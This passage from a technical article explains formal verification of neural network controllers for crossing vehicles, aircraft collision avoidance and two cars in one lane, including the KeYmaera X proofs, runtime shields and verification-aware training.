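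Teuber and colleagues proved the statement about the vehicle in one program and the statement about the network in another, then combined the two results by hand. Daggitt and colleagues also point out that a mistake in copying the property from one program to the other would invalidate the combined result. The newer framework generates both versions of the property from a single definition.

### What "or" does to the search for counterexamples

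Verifiers usually work from a description of a counterexample. In the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a verifier proves a property by showing that no network input fits this description. An "or" in the requirement becomes an "and" in the description, because a counterexample must violate every condition that the "or" joins.

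This is harmless for a simple "or". In the earlier example with two safe ranges, B had to brake at 1.39 m/s² or more, or accelerate at 1.33 m/s² or more. A counterexample is a command above −1.39 m/s² *and* below 1.33 m/s², which is a single interval.

Checking becomes harder when the disjuncts contain "and". The negation of "(a and b) or (c and d)" is "(not a or not b) and (not c or not d)", which expands into four cases. With more disjuncts, the number of cases multiplies, as it did for the clauses of a large junction. Teuber and colleagues found that simple expansion could produce up to 39 trillion separate queries for an aircraft controller.

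They reduced this to about 19,000 by changing the order of the work. They first divide the inputs into regions and then list all the unsafe outputs for each region. In an example with three input regions and seven unsafe combinations, this takes three queries instead of seven, because the verifier works out what the network can output in each region only once.

The two safe ranges also cause a problem that no verifier can fix. Suppose B starts at 10 m/s, between 24 m and 30 m before the zone, and A holds its speed as before. B can go first or second from any of these positions. If the network goes first from 24 m and second from 30 m, then somewhere in between its output must fall in the gap between the safe ranges, for the same reason as in imitation learning. The verifier will find a counterexample however long the network is trained, unless the network makes the order a separate, discrete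 choice.

Many tools also accept only linear conditions, while a stopping distance contains the square of the speed. A program can replace the curve with straight lines, as long as it never excludes a real counterexample. For speeds between 5 and 10 m/s, the tangent to v²/10 at 7.5 m/s is 0.625 m too low at both ends. Using it enlarges the set of states to include a car 9.5 m before the zone at 10 m/s, which can't stop in time whatever the network does. The linear tool would report a false counterexample there.

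Teuber and colleagues remove such false alarms with an exact check. A network with ReLU units is linear within small regions of its input, so around each reported counterexample the program replaces the network with one linear formula and solves the original condition with the squares included. The method finds a counterexample exactly when one exists, at least for numbers of unlimited precision.

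Real networks use rounded numbers, but Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that solvers often treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Rounding matters most when two scores are almost tied, because a tiny error can then change "brake" to "accelerate". The new VNN-LIB 2.0 standard for writing verification queries makes the number type explicit and allows "and", "or" and products of variables, but not every tool can solve every query the format allows. In the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, tools fell back on the older format when a query contained constructs they did not recognize.

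### Aircraft on conflicting courses

There seem to be no published proofs for a network that drives through a road junction. *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020) comes close only in its overview of earlier work, which mentions a study that modelled a coordination protocol for intersections, rather than a trained network, and checked it with a constraint solver.

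The closest result for a neural network concerns aircraft. Two aircraft are clear of each other if they are at least 500 ft apart horizontally *or* at least 100 ft apart vertically. (Teuber and colleagues also write "or" in their definition of a near miss, but they must mean "and", since otherwise any two aircraft at the same height would be in a near miss.) The networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. Each previous piece of advice has its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 units. The verifier checked the networks against an existing safety proof for this kind of advice, assuming that the other aircraft flies level.

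| Previous advice | Result | Time for the full analysis | Time to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb, do not descend (two networks) | safe | 0.28–0.35 h | none exists |
| Climb or descend at a given rate (six networks) | unsafe | 3.7–5.5 h | 0.04–1.4 h |

In one counterexample, the network advises a descent after the pilot has been told to climb, and a near miss follows 6 s later. The two safe networks are a success because the guarantee has no time limit and covers the full range of heights and speeds considered. However, the analysis left out the advice "clear of conflict", and a partial search in which the other aircraft climbed or descended found counterexamples for both safe networks too.

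The junction problem is easier for an aircraft in one respect. The network controls only vertical motion, which determines whether the aircraft passes above or below the other, and the time until they meet is an input. A car at a junction changes that time whenever it brakes. Each network had 270 units, the most the tool had handled.

### Safe behind or safe in front: two cars in one lane

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the same approach to a car on a motorway. It uses a public case study for the conference ABZ 2025, in which a network has to avoid the car ahead or behind in a single lane. The paper shows every step from writing the constraint to determining whether a trained network satisfies it, but does not deal with crossing paths.

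The controlled car decides at least once every T seconds. It can always brake at a guaranteed rate, and can sometimes brake harder. The other car may do anything within its limits. An acceleration is permitted if it is safe with respect to a car in front *or* safe with respect to a car behind.

When the controlled car is behind, the two cars must not overlap, and the controlled car must be able to stop behind the point where the other car would stop under its hardest braking. The calculation distinguishes three cases:

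- If the controlled car brakes at the guaranteed rate or harder, only the guaranteed rate counts, because the extra braking may not last.
- If it brakes more gently but will stand still before the next decision, its stopping distance follows from the braking it has chosen.
- Otherwise, it may keep the chosen acceleration for T seconds before it starts to brake, so it needs extra room for the distance and speed gained.

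The third case gives the RSS following distance, with T as the response time. In the earlier example with both cars at 15 m/s, the controlled car needs the full 25.7 m only if it accelerates. It needs 21.6 m if it keeps its speed and 14.1 m if it brakes, so braking is the only permitted action at a gap of 18 m.

The condition for a car in front of another mirrors the one for a car behind and has the same three cases. The danger now comes from the car behind accelerating as hard as it can, and reaching the speed limit takes the place of stopping, since the car behind can't gain on a car driving at that speed. If neither condition holds for the chosen acceleration, a fallback brakes when the controlled car is behind and accelerates when it is in front.

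This "or" is much easier to handle than the one at a junction because cars in one lane can't swap places. The side of the "or" that applies never changes, so Prebet and colleagues could prove the two sides separately. A controller at a junction has to choose a side and may need to switch partway through.

### The proof in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic describes programs that mix decisions with continuous motion. Its central formula has the form [program] φ, meaning that φ holds after every possible run of the program. For the two cars, the program repeats these steps any number of times:

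1. The other car picks any acceleration within its limits.
2. The controlled car picks a permitted acceleration. It may skip this step if its last decision was less than T seconds ago.
3. A car that has stopped, or has reached the speed limit, stops braking or accelerating.
4. Both cars move according to the equations of motion until the next event, at most until T seconds have passed since the last decision.

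The theorem is that if the fallback can prevent a collision at the start, no run of any length contains a collision. The proof is by induction, using the conditions above with T replaced by the time left until the next decision. Prebet and colleagues carried out the proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and it covers all values of the speeds, braking rates and decision times. The braking rate and the time between decisions may vary during the drive.

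The network outputs a score each for braking, keeping speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest score. A further proof shows that such a controller stays within the permitted behaviour if each decision passes a test. The test again joins its conditions with "or": braking scores highest, or keeping speed scores highest and the gap is long enough for it, or accelerating scores highest and the gap is long enough for that. Prebet and colleagues derived this test from the model automatically, then simplified it with another machine-checked proof. They applied it to verify the network before use, to monitor it and to shield it.

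### A clean test and 11,059 regions of counterexamples

The networks supplied with the case study did not fit its written specification. In the specification, "brake" slows the car down, but in the simulator, highway-env, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. If a car was driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowered the target to 15 m/s, and the car sped up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network whose actions set the acceleration directly, and later an improved one.

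For each network, the verifier listed every region of states in which the network chose a forbidden action. Simulations then started from one state in each region, first with the simulator's ordinary driver controlling the car in front and then with that car braking as hard as possible.

| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of counterexamples | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them all | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
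| Simulated crashes, ordinary front driver | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes, braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The first network had driven without fault in its own simulator, but behind a braking car it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, even though a crash was avoidable from every starting state. It had no crashes with either the monitor, which overrides a forbidden action by braking, or the shield, which picks the permitted action that the network rates highest. Both raised the average reward behind a braking car from 5.4 to 16.5. The main difference was that the shield let the car keep its speed in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitor never did.

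The training explains most of the first network's failure. The front cars in the simulator follow a model of ordinary traffic and very rarely brake hard, so the network had almost no chance to learn how to respond when one does. In training, its own brakes also always delivered the maximum, although the specification guarantees less. Training probably covered only a small part of the starting states that the specification allows.

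For the second network, Prebet and colleagues changed the training accordingly. At every decision, each front car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop. Four out of five runs began in states from which the car could stay safe. Braking now always produced a deceleration of 5 m/s². They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 units, because verification time grows exponentially with network size.

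This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, which is a success by the usual standards of reinforcement learning. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations from these regions produced thousands of crashes. These results are compatible because 1,000 runs without a crash can't rule out a crash rate of 0.3%, and that rate applies only to starting states drawn the same way as in the test, whereas the verifier searches specifically for states in which the network is wrong.

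The retrained network has more crashes in the table than the first, but the counts do not show that it is worse. The regions differ in size, so counting them does not give a probability. The verifier also checked the retrained network with up to five cars on the road and different brakes.

The simulator's time step caused some of the crashes. In 181 cases with the ordinary driver and 40 with the braking driver, the controlled car crashed even if it braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. A program that moves a car by its speed at the start of each step overestimates the braking distance. At 5 m/s² with a step of 0.1 s, it gives 10.5 m instead of 10 m for a car braking from 10 m/s, and the error from 20 m/s is 1 m, so the faster car gains half a metre too much on the slower one. With steps of 0.01 s, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but the car still crashed under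 the network's control in almost all of these cases. Coarse steps therefore do not explain the thousands of other crashes.

So the study ends without a verified network. It does show that a monitor or shield with a proven condition can make a bad network safe within the model, and that a clean record in simulation is weak evidence of safety in rare states. Teuber and colleagues similarly found that an airship controller performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space. They say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe for an unlimited time.

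### Verification inside the training loop

If most trained networks fail verification, training should take the verifier's results into account. One approach is to compute bounds on where the vehicle can go and penalise any unsafe part of them.

Suppose B starts in a box of states between 15 and 14 m before the zone, at 9 to 10 m/s, and the network's output for all these states lies between −4 and −2 m/s². After 0.1 s, B is between 14.12 and 13.01 m before the zone, at 8.6 to 9.8 m/s. Its worst-case stopping margin is 3.4 m, so every state in the box is safe for this step. If that margin were negative, training could use its gradient to adjust the network's weights, because the bounds are computed from the weights by ordinary arithmetic. A penalty on the worst-case margin covers every state in the box, unlike a penalty on a simulated run.

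Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023), in *Failing with Grace*, train a robot controller in this way. They divide the safe states into boxes, bound the next states for each box, and penalise the volume of those bounds that lies outside the safe set. After each round of training, the program splits only the boxes whose next states may be unsafe. For two of the networks, this took 50–60% fewer boxes than a uniform grid. In an H-shaped room, the unsafe area shrank noticeably over 50 rounds but did not disappear. The result is a proven upper limit on how far the robot can leave the safe set in one step, which is useful for a robot that may brush a wall but much less useful for cars at a junction.

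In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) use a relaxed verifier to predict boxes that always contain every possible outcome, many steps ahead. The verifier is fast because the boxes may be wider than necessary. The training loss combines the boxes' distance from the goal, their overlap with obstacles, their size, and how much they still change late in the run. Training uses no expert and no separate reward.

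The main test is a simple steered vehicle that has to pass two obstacles, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each starting coordinate. The trained network reached the goal in 24 steps, and none of the predicted boxes touched an obstacle. A simpler linear controller also avoided the obstacles in sampled runs, but its boxes overlapped one, so the fast verifier could not prove it safe. A simulated quadrotor with six state variables passed the same kind of test over 20 steps. On a separate problem, a standard oscillator, Chaudhury and colleagues report a training time of 44.5 s, against 187.6 s for an earlier method that estimates gradients numerically.

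Two networks trained with a high and a low penalty on the size of the boxes drove almost identically, but the fast verifier gave much tighter bounds for the network with the higher penalty. Training can thus make a network easier to verify with almost no change in how it drives. In another run, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22. Once the vehicle is in the step 22 box, it can never leave, so a calculation over a limited time gives a guarantee with no time limit.

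The penalties alone don't guarantee that the network meets the constraint, as Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge, so the finished network still has to pass the check. The obstacles in both studies are also stationary. With two crossing cars, a box drawn around the possible positions could include a collision even if every run is safe. If A goes first from some starting states and B from others, the cars might be at (9, −1) in one run and (−1, 9) in another, with A's position given first. Both are safe, but the smallest box around them contains (4, 4), where the cars collide. The program would have to split the starting states by which car goes first before it computes any bounds.

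Retraining on counterexamples is the other common approach. The program trains on sampled states, asks a solver for a state that violates the requirement, adds it to the samples and trains again until the solver finds none. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes such a combination of sampling and solving for networks that serve as safety certificates, and for controllers trained along with them. The result is a proof if the loop ends, but it may not end. Chaudhury and colleagues object that it isn't obvious which points to add in each round, or how many. With 11,059 regions to choose from, the question is a practical one. (The retrained motorway network is not an example of this method, since it got more dangerous situations in general but not the counterexamples themselves.)

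The solver is often the slow part of the loop. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces it with linear bounds for learned barrier functions. The paper reports getting better results than solver-based tools and verifying much larger networks. This method could help check barrier functions like those in the earlier comparison, which still accepted some states from which a filter may fail.

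### Perception errors and wrong assumptions about drivers

All these proofs start from numbers such as the gap and the speed of the car in front. In the motorway example at 15 m/s, the controlled car needs a gap of at least 14.1 m to remain safe by braking. If its sensors report 14.5 m when the gap is 13.5 m, the network may do what the proof requires and the car may still crash. The crosswind proof allows for this by assuming a maximum sensor error, but no such limit covers a car that the sensors miss altogether.

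*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verifies networks that work directly from camera images. It describes each image by eight numbers and checks that the controller outputs no unsafe action when those numbers are within chosen ranges. The approach can include effects such as motion blur. The result doesn't cover images outside those ranges, and somebody still has to decide which ranges correspond to "a car is approaching from the left".

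Assumptions about other drivers also limit the proofs. Like the RSS distance, the gap in the motorway proof is too short if the car in front brakes harder than assumed, and the single-lane model leaves out cars that cut in from the next lane.

A running system can detect some of these failures. The shield that Prebet and colleagues used normally compares the observed motion with the model and relies on the proof only while the two match. In their simulator, the two matched so rarely that this comparison would have switched the shield off in most states. The researchers relaxed the comparison to a check that braking from the current state could still prevent a crash.
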